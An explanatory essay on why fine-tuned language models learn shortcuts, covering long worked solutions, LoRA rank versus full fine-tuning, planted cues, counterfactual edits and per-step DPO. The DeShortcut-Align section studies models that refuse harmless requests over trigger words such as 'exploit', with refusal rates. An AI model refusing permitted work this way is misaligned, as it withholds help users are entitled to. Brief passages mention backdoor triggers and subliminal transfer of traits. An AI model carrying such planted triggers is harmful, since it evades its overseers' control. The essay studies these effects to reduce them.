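With worked solutions, a model doesn't have to do everything in one pass, but small models can struggle to learn from long ones. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on between 8,000 and 220,000 maths solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that writes at length and often rechecks its work. After 8,000 examples, Gemma 3 1B's accuracy had fallen to about a quarter of its original level. Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly exceeded its original accuracy after 32,000 examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B never recovered. Its accuracy was 14% before training and 11% after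 220,000 examples.

Luo and colleagues found that the models picked up the teacher's style first. After 8,000 examples, about 75% of the Qwen models' answers contained some reflection, such as going back to check a step, up from below 5%. The answers also became much longer, which gave errors more chances to accumulate. For example, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake would complete 20 steps correctly 82% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time.

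A larger training set also means more training, so the recovery with larger sets may come from the extra training rather than the extra data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by fixing the number of weight updates at 51,200. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on hard maths and science questions after seeing 51,200 examples once, and 39% after seeing 1,600 examples 32 times. Much of the gap came from unfinished answers, as models completed 24% of their answers after a single pass and 89% after 32. Repetition helped only up to a point, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at eight passes and had fallen by more than half by 128.

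New examples still have some value once the model has had enough repetition. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on either 2,500 or 20,000 examples, with eight passes and the same number of updates in each run. The larger set raised its score on a maths competition from 61.7% to 66.0%, although that run also used larger batches. The effect of more training also depends on the teacher model that generated the solutions. When Kopiczko and colleagues quadrupled the number of updates, Olmo3-7B's best average accuracy rose from 26.1% to 35.5% with solutions from an 8-billion-parameter teacher, but fell from 21.6% to 20.8% with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher. None of these benchmarks isolates a particular shortcut, so they measure how well the models learned from long solutions, and only indirectly whether they reason by the intended procedure.

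Training on a much stronger teacher's answers can make a student model worse. In one study, Qwen models got worse at maths after fine-tuning on chat answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Across the study's wider set of student–teacher pairs, students mostly kept their scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions and instruction following, but some lost a lot on problems that need long reasoning. The student probably adopts the teacher's way of writing out its reasoning but reasons badly in that style. A little further training on the student's own earlier answers to unrelated chat questions usually recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the ability was still there. The recovery was less complete for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after full fine-tuning.

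A drop in accuracy after training on teacher data is weak evidence that the student has learned a shortcut. Before concluding that it has, developers can train the student briefly on its own earlier answers and test it again. They could also have the student rewrite the teacher's solutions in its own style before training, or mix some of its own answers into the data, but both ideas still need testing.

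### When more data works

More data should remove a shortcut when it makes the shortcut succeed less often in training. Varied move names did this in Sokoban, where relying on the old names went from always right to useless. Worked solutions do it by adding steps that the shortcut cannot predict. Before training on a new batch, a developer who suspects a particular cue can measure how often that cue alone gives the right answer in the old data and in the new. If the two rates are the same, the batch can help mainly by making the exceptions harder to memorise. If the shortcut already fails often, as it did in the GPT-2 experiment, the more likely obstacle is that the model cannot learn the intended procedure as the training data present it.

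## The case for full fine-tuning or other LoRA targets

If a model cannot learn the intended procedure from its training data, developers can change which weights they train, by full fine-tuning or by choosing other LoRA targets. Because the data and the loss stay the same, this can change only which rules the model is able to learn and which it learns first.

### Does a low-rank update have enough room?

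LoRA with rank 1 adds the correction uvᵀ to a weight matrix, where u and v are each a single column of numbers. For an input x, the output of the matrix changes by

u · (vᵀx)

The number in brackets measures how strongly x contains the pattern v, and the output shifts in the direction u in proportion to it. This is enough for a simple cue, since v can detect a telltale word and u can push the model towards the answer that usually goes with it. A procedure such as adding two numbers and comparing the sum with 10 probably needs many patterns, each with its own response. If the rank is too low for all of them, the model may learn the cue instead. Full fine-tuning avoids this limit because it can change a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns in 4,096 independent directions.

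Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis from Brown University, puts the argument in mathematical form. An adapter (the trained LoRA correction) of rank r can represent a direction d to the extent of

‖Pᵣd‖

which is the length that remains of d after projection onto the r directions open to LoRA. Mateos Salles assumes that a cue takes up about one direction, so that ranks above 1 add little to it, whereas the features of the real task spread over many directions and gain from every increase in rank. The thesis presents this as a set of plausible assumptions and not as a proof.

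### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate in every condition. On an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning lowered the loss at almost the same pace. Lower-rank LoRA kept up until the adapter ran out of capacity, then learned more slowly. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning at every rank, but both methods did best with small batches.

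Small datasets seldom exceed a LoRA adapter's capacity. Llama 3.1 8B has more than 200 matrices that LoRA can target, so even rank 1 gives about 3 million trainable parameters. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter after long training, which would give this adapter room for 6 million bits. A thousand yes/no answers contain at most 1,000 bits. Ten thousand worked solutions of 200 tokens each contain about 2 million bits, at the typical figure of 1 bit per token. With 5,000 tokens each, they would contain 50 million bits, which is too much for rank 1 but not for rank 256, with its 0.7 billion trainable parameters. This arithmetic only rules out the simplest argument for full fine-tuning, that an adapter is too small to store the training data. An adapter that can store the answers may still be unable to express the procedure for finding them.

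Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, needs even less capacity. On grade-school and competition maths, Llama 3.1 8B earned the same reward with rank 1 as with full fine-tuning. An outcome reward carries about one bit per attempt, so a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each supplies at most 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of trainable parameters at rank 1. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B, LoRA and full fine-tuning also performed alike on competition maths problems outside the training set, and both produced models that backtracked and checked their work. The model-hosting company Hugging Face, in a guide also called *LoRA Without Regret*, got matching reward curves from rank 1 and full fine-tuning on SmolLM3-3B. A low rank evidently does not confine a model to crude rules, at least when the pretrained model already has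 the skills that the rewards bring out.

These experiments measured loss, reward and accuracy, but did not test for shortcuts. In the toy task about a + b, for example, a model trained with LoRA and a fully fine-tuned one might both use only a. LoRA would then match full fine-tuning on loss, but both models would get 3 + 9 wrong. The results weaken the claim that LoRA has too little capacity, but they don't show which rule either method learns.

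### Attention or feed-forward layers

The original LoRA work adapted only the attention matrices, and many developers did the same. Thinking Machines found that adapting only these matrices slows learning. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion trainable parameters did worse than a feed-forward-only adapter with 0.24 billion, and adapting both kinds of matrix was no better than adapting the feed-forward matrices alone. The methods ranked the same on a small reasoning dataset and in reinforcement learning.

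A possible explanation concerns how training on one token affects predictions for another. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the log probability of token i. A small training step on token j changes the log probability of token i in proportion to

K(i, j) = gᵢ · gⱼ

This product is a sum over all the trainable parameters, so the layers with the most parameters contribute the most to it. In these models, those are the feed-forward layers. Applying LoRA to every layer leaves K roughly as it is in full fine-tuning, while applying it only to attention removes the largest part of K.

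But slower learning might be worth accepting if the attention layers learned better rules. The best reason to think they would comes from *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024), which trained a two-layer transformer on sequences with a recurring trigger token. Half the time, the token after the trigger was a target that differed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to look back through the sequence to find it. The other half of the time, it was a fixed noise token, which the model could predict just by associating it with the trigger.

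The model first learned the noise association and later learned to look back for the target. After training, it gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, which matched the data. When Chen, Bruna and Bietti deleted the second feed-forward layer, the probability of the target rose to about 0.98. The feed-forward layer had stored the noise association, while the attention layer had learned to find the target and ignore the noise.

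Something similar happens in the pretrained model Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", it gives "the" a probability of 50% and "Spain" 8%. When researchers replaced feed-forward weights with a low-rank approximation, the probability of "the" fell to 3% and that of "Spain" rose to 30%. On this view, training only the attention matrices makes it harder for the model to store a new cue and easier for it to learn to use the question.

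This conclusion has two weaknesses. First, Chen, Bruna and Bietti also trained a model without feed-forward layers, and it stored the noise association in a single direction of an attention matrix. Attention can therefore hold a cue when the model has no feed-forward layers, and a rank-1 update is enough to represent a single direction. Second, the associations they studied depend only on the last token, whereas many shortcuts depend on several words that are far apart. For instance, a model needs attention to apply BERT's overlap rule, because the rule compares the hypothesis with the premise.

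Some faults come from the training labels, and no choice of LoRA targets can fix them. MuveraAI's *Where did Controversial go?* describes three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small safety classifier that rates texts on a three-level scale that includes "Controversial". The adapters differed only in their targets. All three models, including the attention-only and feed-forward-only ones, stopped using "Controversial" because the training labels had only two values. The attention-only model found the most unsafe texts, but largely by raising more false alarms. The account is short and self-published, and it concerns a lost category rather than a shortcut.

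### Planting a shortcut in one token

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues at Brown University (2025) directly tested how LoRA's rank affects reliance on a shortcut. They planted cues in the training data, for instance by adding a date to the texts of one class. In one example, "2014-09-25" appears before a sentence of company news. Leftover web formatting or a template could introduce such a cue by accident.

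Mateos Salles reports that a date in a film review can decide how a model fine-tuned with LoRA at rank 64 classifies it. A model trained on unaltered reviews assigned 14,003 of 25,000 test reviews to class 0. Another model was trained with a date in every class 0 review and in no class 1 review. When every test review contained a date, this model assigned 24,686 of them to class 0. A model trained with the dates in class 1 instead assigned 24,488 to class 1. The dates varied from review to review, so the models had learned to react to dates in general. The date had never pointed to the wrong class in training, so the models were never penalized for relying on it.

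The effect of rank depended on how heavily the researchers marked the texts. They now planted dates in half of the training examples of one class, and measured the gap between accuracy on a test set with dates planted in the same way and accuracy on a clean one. With one date per review, the smallest model's gap grew with rank, while its clean accuracy hardly changed. When dates made up 10% of each marked review, the gap usually shrank with rank. The table shows the gap in percentage points for this heavier marking, next to the thesis's results for full fine-tuning:

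| Model | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic XS (22 million parameters) | 20.1 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| Snowflake Arctic L (335 million) | 11.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| OpenELM 270M | 18.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| OpenELM 3B | 8.6 | 1.2 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.4 | 1.1 | 6.2 |

Mateos Salles explains the reversal with the projection argument. A single date is enough to lower the loss, so extra rank makes the model's response to it cleaner. With heavy marking, the model learns the cue so early that the cue soon stops driving the training, and extra rank then goes to the real task. But heavier marking only makes the dates easier to notice, not more informative, because they occur in the same share of reviews in both settings.

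Part of the reversal may come from short training. The smallest model trained for only 500 steps, and with more training the advantage of high rank almost disappeared:

| Training steps | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 64 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20.1 | 7.0 | 13.2 |
| 5,000 | 7.0 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 30,000 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 0.9 |

The pattern for light marking is also mixed. On Snowflake Arctic L, the gap rose with rank when the planted token was a country name (from 0.7 to 3.0 points) or a piece of web formatting (0.7 to 2.8), but fell slightly for dates (4.2 to 3.6).

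The gap is also an imperfect measure of reliance on the cue, because a date can raise accuracy only on reviews that the model would otherwise get wrong. If a model gets 95% of the clean reviews right, dates in half of one class can add at most about 1.25 points, even if the model relies on every date. The gaps of around 1 point for Llama 3.2 3B with LoRA could therefore reflect skill at classifying film reviews rather than resistance to the cue. Planting dates in the opposite class would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that relies on dates would misclassify those reviews.

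On both 3-billion-parameter models, full fine-tuning left a larger gap than LoRA at any rank the thesis tested. This goes against the idea that low rank causes shortcuts, but the comparison is loose because the thesis does not report the strength of the marking with the full fine-tuning results. Larger size did not clearly prevent the gap, since a 24-billion-parameter model still had one of 12.3 points after LoRA training.

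The effect of rank also depended on the type of attack in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025). Higher ranks made models more robust to generally corrupted training data but more vulnerable to backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted to control the answer.

### Removing the shortcut after full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning has another possible advantage, which is that developers may be able to take a shortcut out of the finished update. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fully fine-tuned three models of 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. They then wrote the difference for each matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

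ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is the singular value decomposition, which orders the pieces by their size σ. Sun and Troitskii kept the largest pieces, deleted the rest (the tail) and tested the model without further training.

They used four classification tasks with known shortcuts. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, mentions of demographic groups often accompany toxic labels. In the other three, shared words hint that one sentence entails another (MNLI), that evidence supports a claim (FEVER), or that two questions mean the same (QQP). The gap here is accuracy on groups where the shortcut works minus accuracy on groups where it fails. The table shows how much of the gap truncation removed at a cost of less than 2 points of accuracy:

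| Model | CivilComments | MNLI | FEVER | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 41% | 42% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 42% | 23% | 34% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% | 44% | 38% |

The best results came from keeping only 5 to 20% of the pieces. According to the abstract, reductions on CivilComments were up to fivefold, but the largest reduction in the table is 68%, or roughly threefold. In most cases, more than half of the gap remained.

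Sun and Troitskii suggest that full fine-tuning puts broad patterns of the task into the large pieces of the update and less consistent patterns, including shortcuts, into the small ones. They got a worse trade-off between accuracy and gap when they kept the smallest pieces or a random selection instead of the largest, so it matters which pieces are kept. They concede that truncation may also work partly by moving the model back towards its original, less biased state. A control that shrinks the whole update evenly would help distinguish these explanations.

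The method also needs some labels, although it is described as label-free. Truncation itself uses none, but Sun and Troitskii chose the share of pieces to keep by measuring the gap, which requires test examples labelled by group. They appear to have measured the benefit on the same examples, which would make the reductions look somewhat too large.

LoRA didn't produce the same benefit as truncated full fine-tuning on CivilComments at any rank from 16 to 256. At low ranks, LoRA sometimes had a smaller gap than full fine-tuning, but only because it had learned the task less well. At equal accuracy, truncated full fine-tuning had a smaller gap than LoRA on all three models, although this advantage shrank as model size increased. Truncated full fine-tuning may therefore be better than LoRA, but these results don't show that full fine-tuning without truncation is.

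Truncation also gives little help in choosing LoRA targets. When Sun and Troitskii truncated only some layers, the feed-forward layers accounted for much of the improvement on CivilComments in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but no single group of layers did in the 7-billion-parameter model. Apparently, there is no fixed set of layers that a developer could leave untrained to avoid shortcuts.

Full fine-tuning can also make a model rely almost completely on a cue. Sun and Troitskii put a marker in front of every negative film review in a training set and none of the positive ones. The original 0.5-billion-parameter model judged about 88% of reviews correctly. After full fine-tuning, it scored 51% on a test where the marker was equally common in both classes. The reported gap of 83 points implies that it scored about 93% where the marker pointed to the right answer and 10% where it pointed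 to the wrong one.

They describe the marker as the only signal available to learn from, but the reviews still expressed an opinion, which the model could already recognise fairly well. The marker was more reliable in training because it was always right. Truncation could restore accuracy only by undoing almost all of the fine-tuning.

### The learning rate can imitate an effect of rank

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Thinking Machines found that LoRA needs a rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does. Researchers who use the same rate for both may train LoRA too little or full fine-tuning too aggressively, and then mistake the result for a difference in what the methods can learn.

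Comparisons between ranks have a similar problem. In practice, developers multiply LoRA's correction by a scaling factor:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and the first training step is expected to change each of them equally. With a fixed α, dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the initial change doesn't depend on the rank. If α grows in proportion to r, it cancels the division, and the initial change is 16 times as large for a rank-256 adapter as for a rank-16 adapter at the same learning rate. Sun and Troitskii set α to 2r and do not mention tuning the learning rate for each rank. If they used a single rate, that may have caused some of the underfitting they observed at low ranks.

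The fine-tuning method can affect whether subliminal learning occurs, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's seemingly unrelated output. For example, if researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and then train a student on lists of numbers the teacher writes, the student starts to name cats as its favourite animal. Early studies found that students acquired such traits at middle LoRA ranks, but not at very low ranks or with full fine-tuning.

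Later experiments with Qwen2.5-7B reproduced this pattern when every rank had the same learning rate. When each rank had its best learning rate, models trained at low ranks acquired the trait too. Models trained on 10,000 examples with rank 256 or full fine-tuning still did not acquire it at any learning rate, but they did with enough data. More varied data worked better than repetition, as 25,800 examples seen twice had a stronger effect than 10,000 seen 40 times.

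A liking for cats doesn't help the student give right answers, so it isn't a shortcut. The experiments still offer some support for full fine-tuning, because low-rank adapters needed much less data to pick up an incidental pattern, even after tuning. But in a second setting, where a 1-billion-parameter model learned a liking for owls from preference pairs, the trait grew stronger as the rank increased. So neither low nor high rank reliably prevents a model from learning unwanted patterns.

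The Brown experiments used one learning rate for all ranks on models with fewer than a billion parameters. The gap between ranks also shrank considerably with longer training, so the results may partly reflect how far each adapter's training had progressed after 500 steps. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate for each method and compare shortcut reliance between models with equal accuracy on ordinary questions.

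### What the choice of weights can change

Raising the LoRA rank, adding feed-forward targets or switching to full fine-tuning can help when a model has too little capacity for its training data. Capacity is most likely to run short with large sets of long worked solutions. A developer can detect the shortage by tuning the learning rate for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, then checking whether LoRA's training loss stays higher. If the model already fits its training set and fails only where a shortcut fails, too little capacity is a poor explanation.

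These choices can also affect which rule the model learns when the shortcut and the intended rule have nearly the same loss, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. In the experiments with planted tokens and subliminal traits, a higher rank sometimes strengthened the unwanted pattern and sometimes weakened it. Developers also cannot count on a low rank to stop a model from memorising the exceptions to a shortcut. Storing fifty yes/no exceptions takes at most 50 bits, and even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million trainable parameters.

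Relying on a shortcut gives the same loss whichever weights are trained, from a rank-1 adapter to the whole model. A developer who suspects LoRA is the problem can train the same model on the same data with full fine-tuning and test both versions on questions where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If both fail in the same way, changing the rank or targets is unlikely to help, and the next thing to change is the data or the training signal.

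## The case for contrastive data

Contrastive data consists of pairs of examples that differ mainly in what matters. A pair can be two questions (a contrast pair) or a better and a worse answer to the same question (a preference pair). Contrast pairs work with the ordinary SFT loss and change only which questions the model sees. Preference pairs need a different loss, because the SFT loss would train the model to reproduce the worse answer too.

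### What one edit does to a cue

In the toy task of deciding whether a + b is at least 10, the shortcut is to answer yes whenever a is at least 5. For 6 + 2, this gives yes, but the right answer is no. Changing the 2 to a 7 makes the right answer yes, and the shortcut still gives yes. Any rule that ignores b gives the same answer to both questions, so it gets exactly one of them wrong.

Suppose a developer does this to a whole training set of 1,000 sums, 950 of which fit the shortcut. Each sum gets a twin with the same a and the opposite answer, which is possible for every digit except a = 0. The shortcut is right on the 950 originals that fit it and on the twins of the other 50. It now succeeds on 1,000 of 2,000 sums, and its lowest possible loss rises from 0.199 to 0.693 nats.

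Adding 900 exceptions to the original set would have the same effect, but choosing them would require knowing the cue. An editor needs to know only what determines the answer, because anything the edit leaves unchanged, including cues nobody has noticed, occurs equally often with each answer.

Pairs also make it harder for a model to keep a shortcut by memorising the exceptions. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, a linear model memorised them using random numbers that identified each item. An item and its edited copy would share those numbers, so the model could not use them to tell the two apart. It could still memorise the edited part, which is the part it is supposed to use.

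### Early results with edited questions

After BERT failed on HANS, McCoy and colleagues retrained it on MNLI plus 30,000 HANS-like examples, a set about 8% the size of MNLI. This improved its accuracy on HANS and on a separate test of word overlap, where the gains were large for short sentences and modest for long ones.

They also left some kinds of sentence out of the additions to see whether BERT would handle them anyway. One was the passive premise that entails its hypothesis, as "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". BERT scored 0% on these, probably because the additions still contained many passive premises, none of which entailed its hypothesis. BERT seems to have replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means no entailment.

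In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews to reverse their verdict, and to edit sentence pairs from SNLI, a forerunner of MNLI, so that a different label became correct. The workers were instructed to avoid unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes to revise, and the whole study cost $10,778.

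The edits removed cues that nobody had listed in advance. Simple linear models trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so these words appeared in both versions of a review and no longer predicted whether it was positive. The result was similar for sentence pairs. A classifier trained on 500,000 original SNLI pairs scored 69% when it saw only the hypothesis, although the task is impossible without the premise. After training on a smaller set that included edited pairs, it scored 44%, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common label.

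BERT's results on full sentence pairs show both the gain and the price:

| Training set | Original test pairs | Edited test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 pairs, about four-fifths of them edited | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 64.3% |

On edited pairs, the small mixed set beat a set 60 times as large. However, the same editing process produced both the training and test pairs, so BERT may have partly learned what edits look like. Text from other sources is a more independent test. BERT scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews when trained on 3,400 film reviews, half of them edited, compared with 80.0% when trained on 3,400 unedited ones. Training on the half-edited set also gave better results on Twitter posts (82.9% against 79.3%) and Yelp reviews (89.4% against 85.3%).

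### What the editors leave unchanged

Features that an edit leaves unchanged appear with both labels, so a model can't learn from the pair that they matter. In an example from *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021), the premise describes two children eating pizza. An editor makes the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". Both versions contain the word "two", so a model trained only on this pair learns to rely on the verb and ignore the number. It may then wrongly accept "The three children near the lady are eating something".

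The toy task has the same problem. If an editor changes only b, the shortcut moves from a to b, because larger values of b are more often paired with yes. Suppose each a from 1 to 9 is equally common and b is chosen at random from the values that give the required answer. A model can then ignore a, answer yes whenever b is 5 or more, and be right about 86% of the time. If the editor instead changes a in half of the pairs and b in the other half, a model that uses just one number will be right only about 68% of the time.

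Joshi and He don't dispute that editors change words that matter. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up to the first edited datasets, supports this, since it found that corrupting the edited words harmed models more than corrupting the rest of the text. Joshi and He object that editors change only some of the words that matter. They prove that, for a linear model, edits can do more harm than good if the edited features carry too small a share of the genuine signal.

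Joshi and He then sorted the edits of SNLI pairs by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,400 examples at a time. Compared with training on unedited pairs, training on edits that insert words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9 to 79.3%, but lowered it from 75.2 to 67.8% on edits that replace words and from 69.3 to 55.0% on edits that add or remove a negation. When they mixed more types of edit into a set of the same size, accuracy rose on MNLI, the out-of-distribution test.

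Editors' habits can also become cues. An easy way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise is to add "not", and negation words predicted contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in the original data. On pairs from two test sets where negation does not signal contradiction, models trained on edited data scored 49.6% and 55.7%, while those trained on original data scored 57.5% and 63.3%. Editing also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. Models trained on either kind of data got fewer than 10% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right.

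More edits of the same kind did not solve the problem. On MNLI, training on edited SNLI data beat training on unedited data only below about 2,000 examples. Better pretraining also reduced the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% with the larger edited set and 59.7% with unedited data, a difference well within the variation between runs. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the edited set and 73.8% with unedited data. Today's small models have had far more pretraining than RoBERTa, so they may gain even less from general-purpose edits.

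A natural response is to make the edits more varied. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) retrieve naturally occurring sentences and have a language model use them to guide its edits. They report better out-of-distribution accuracy than other ways of adding data give, on both sentence pairs and reviews. But variety helps only if a person or program proposes the right edits. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) notes that adding one kind of example often improves accuracy only on that kind. Even the benefit of HANS-like examples carried over to another overlap test only for sentences of similar length.

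### Finding trigger words by masking

Developers can measure which words a trained model reacts to instead of guessing which features matter. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that have learned to refuse harmful requests and now also refuse harmless ones. For instance, a model may refuse a question about defending a website because the question contains the word "exploit".

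Their method takes a harmful request that the model refuses, hides one word at a time, and measures how much the probability of the refusal changes. For word i, the score is

score(i) = | average over t of [log P(yₜ | request without word i) − log P(yₜ | full request)] |

where y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the refusal. Liu and colleagues average this score over three ways of formatting the request. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests that contain the highest-scoring words, such as a question from a student of computer security, and another model writes helpful answers. Training on these together with the harmful requests means that a model that refuses whenever it sees a trigger word is now often wrong.

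The contrasts reduced one shortcut and strengthened another. The models also relied on the chat template, the fixed formatting that surrounds a user's message, and refused fewer harmful requests without it. Liu and colleagues therefore added consistency training, which hides the template from the model and trains it to give the same safe response as before. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

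| Training | Harmless requests refused | Loss of safety without the template (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.7% | 12.8 |
| SFT with contrasts | 28.0% | 14.4 |
| SFT with contrasts and consistency training | 33.7% | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.3% | 6.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with contrasts | 28.7% | 12.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with contrasts and consistency training | 31.0% | 3.6 |

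With reinforcement learning, the contrasts alone nearly doubled the model's reliance on the template. One would expect this if a model that loses one easy cue turns to the next easiest.

Masking also explains only part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues built the contrasts around randomly chosen words, the SFT model's refusals of harmless requests fell from 48.7% to 35.3%, about two-thirds of the reduction with masking. The choice of words mattered more for safety. The model blocked 90.2% of harmful requests after ordinary SFT, 85.9% with masking, and 80.2% with random words.

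This only partly answers Joshi and He. Masking single words will miss a cue that depends on several words at once, such as BERT's overlap rule. A high score also doesn't prove that the model is using a shortcut, since some words should change the answer. In the toy task, a low score would be the warning sign, because hiding b would barely affect the model's answer. Refusing a request is also much simpler than solving a problem in several steps, so the method would need to be tested separately on reasoning tasks.

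### Learning from a better and a worse answer

Preference pairs keep the question fixed and vary the answer. The most common way to train on them is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a question x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, the loss is

L = −log σ(m)

m = β · [log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))]

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to an answer, π₀ is the same probability before DPO training, and β is a constant, often about 0.1. The function σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ) turns the margin m into a number between 0 and 1. The margin is positive when training has made the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. It starts at zero, where the loss is ln 2, about 0.693.

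The gradient shows what each training step does:

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

Moving against this gradient makes the better answer more likely and the worse answer less likely. The factor σ(−m) scales the update. It is 0.5 at the start and approaches zero once the model separates the two answers clearly. With β = 0.1, the factor has fallen to 0.39 by the time the better answer has become ten times as likely and the worse one a tenth as likely.

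SFT only raises the probability of the given answer, including any wrong or irrelevant steps in it. DPO trains on a preferred answer and a rejected one. Any opening they share cancels out of the gradient, so the model learns from the difference between them. This is an advantage if the answers differ where the reasoning goes wrong.

### Correct solutions with bad steps

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared training on correct and incorrect solutions, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-Math and Llama 2. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset.

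More correct solutions helped, but slowly. With D training problems, the error rate fell roughly as

error ∝ D^(−0.15) on GSM8K, and error ∝ D^(−0.05) on MATH

Doubling the data therefore cut errors by about 10% on GSM8K and 3% on MATH. If the trend continued, halving the error rate would take about 100 times as much data on GSM8K and about a million times as much on MATH.

The small model's own solutions worked better than those from larger models. Setlur and colleagues had the fine-tuned model attempt each problem 100 times and kept up to four different correct solutions. Training on these worked as well as training on twice as many problems with the larger models' solutions. Even with one solution per problem, the model's own solutions were better by more than a percentage point. The original model already assigned them a higher probability than the larger models' solutions, so training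 on them probably led to less memorisation.

But when they kept adding self-generated solutions to the same problems, accuracy stopped improving, and on GSM8K it eventually got worse. They had checked only the final answers, and a solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step. In one of their examples, Betty has half the money she needs for a $100 wallet. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much. The model correctly calculated that the gifts came to $45, then wrote that Betty needed 100 × 2 = $200. The next line used half of 100 instead, and the solution reached the right answer, $5.

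SFT on such a solution teaches the model to write the doubling step too. The model may also learn to associate that step with the correct one that follows. To test whether this does harm, Setlur and colleagues inserted bad steps into correct solutions without changing the final answers. A model trained on the altered solutions did worse than the SFT model that had produced them, and often wrote more bad steps.

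### The first pit

A model can learn from wrong solutions which steps to avoid, but only if training identifies those steps. Standard DPO pairs a whole correct solution with a whole wrong one. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments, this didn't improve on SFT, even when they tuned β or added more problems.

Suppose the model gets Betty's problem wrong as follows. After each step, the researchers let it finish the solution several times and record how often it reaches $5. The percentages here are invented for illustration:

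| Step | Continuations that reach $5 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 70% | |
| 1. Betty has 100 / 2 = $50. | 80% | +10 |
| 2. Her grandparents give her 2 × 15 = $30. | 80% | 0 |
| 3. She now has 50 + 30 = $80. | 0% | −80 |
| 4. She still needs 100 − 80 = $20. | 0% | 0 |

The model went wrong in step 3, where it left out the parents' $15. Step 4 is correct arithmetic based on a wrong total. Standard DPO makes the whole solution less likely, including the two correct steps at the start. Per-step DPO is based on the *first pit*, the earliest step from which the model can no longer recover. Setlur and colleagues generated five continuations from each step and treated the step as recoverable if any of them succeeded. They then cut off the wrong solution after the first pit and used the shortened version as the worse answer.

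Models trained with this method did as well as SFT models trained on eight times as many problems. The method also reversed some of the damage from bad steps, improving accuracy by more than 6% in the model that had learned from altered solutions. On MATH, adding pairs that targeted bad steps in *correct* solutions reduced errors further.

The last column of the table connects this method to reinforcement learning. It shows each step's advantage:

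A(step) = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step)

where Q is the chance of reaching the right answer. Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning trains the model to imitate its own steps, giving each a weight of e^(A/β). With β = 0.3, the wrong third step has a weight of e^(−0.8/0.3), or about 0.07. Suppose that writing "She now has 50 + 15 + 30 = $95" instead would raise the chance of success from 80 to 100%. This step would have a weight of e^(0.2/0.3), or about 1.95, which is 28 times as much.

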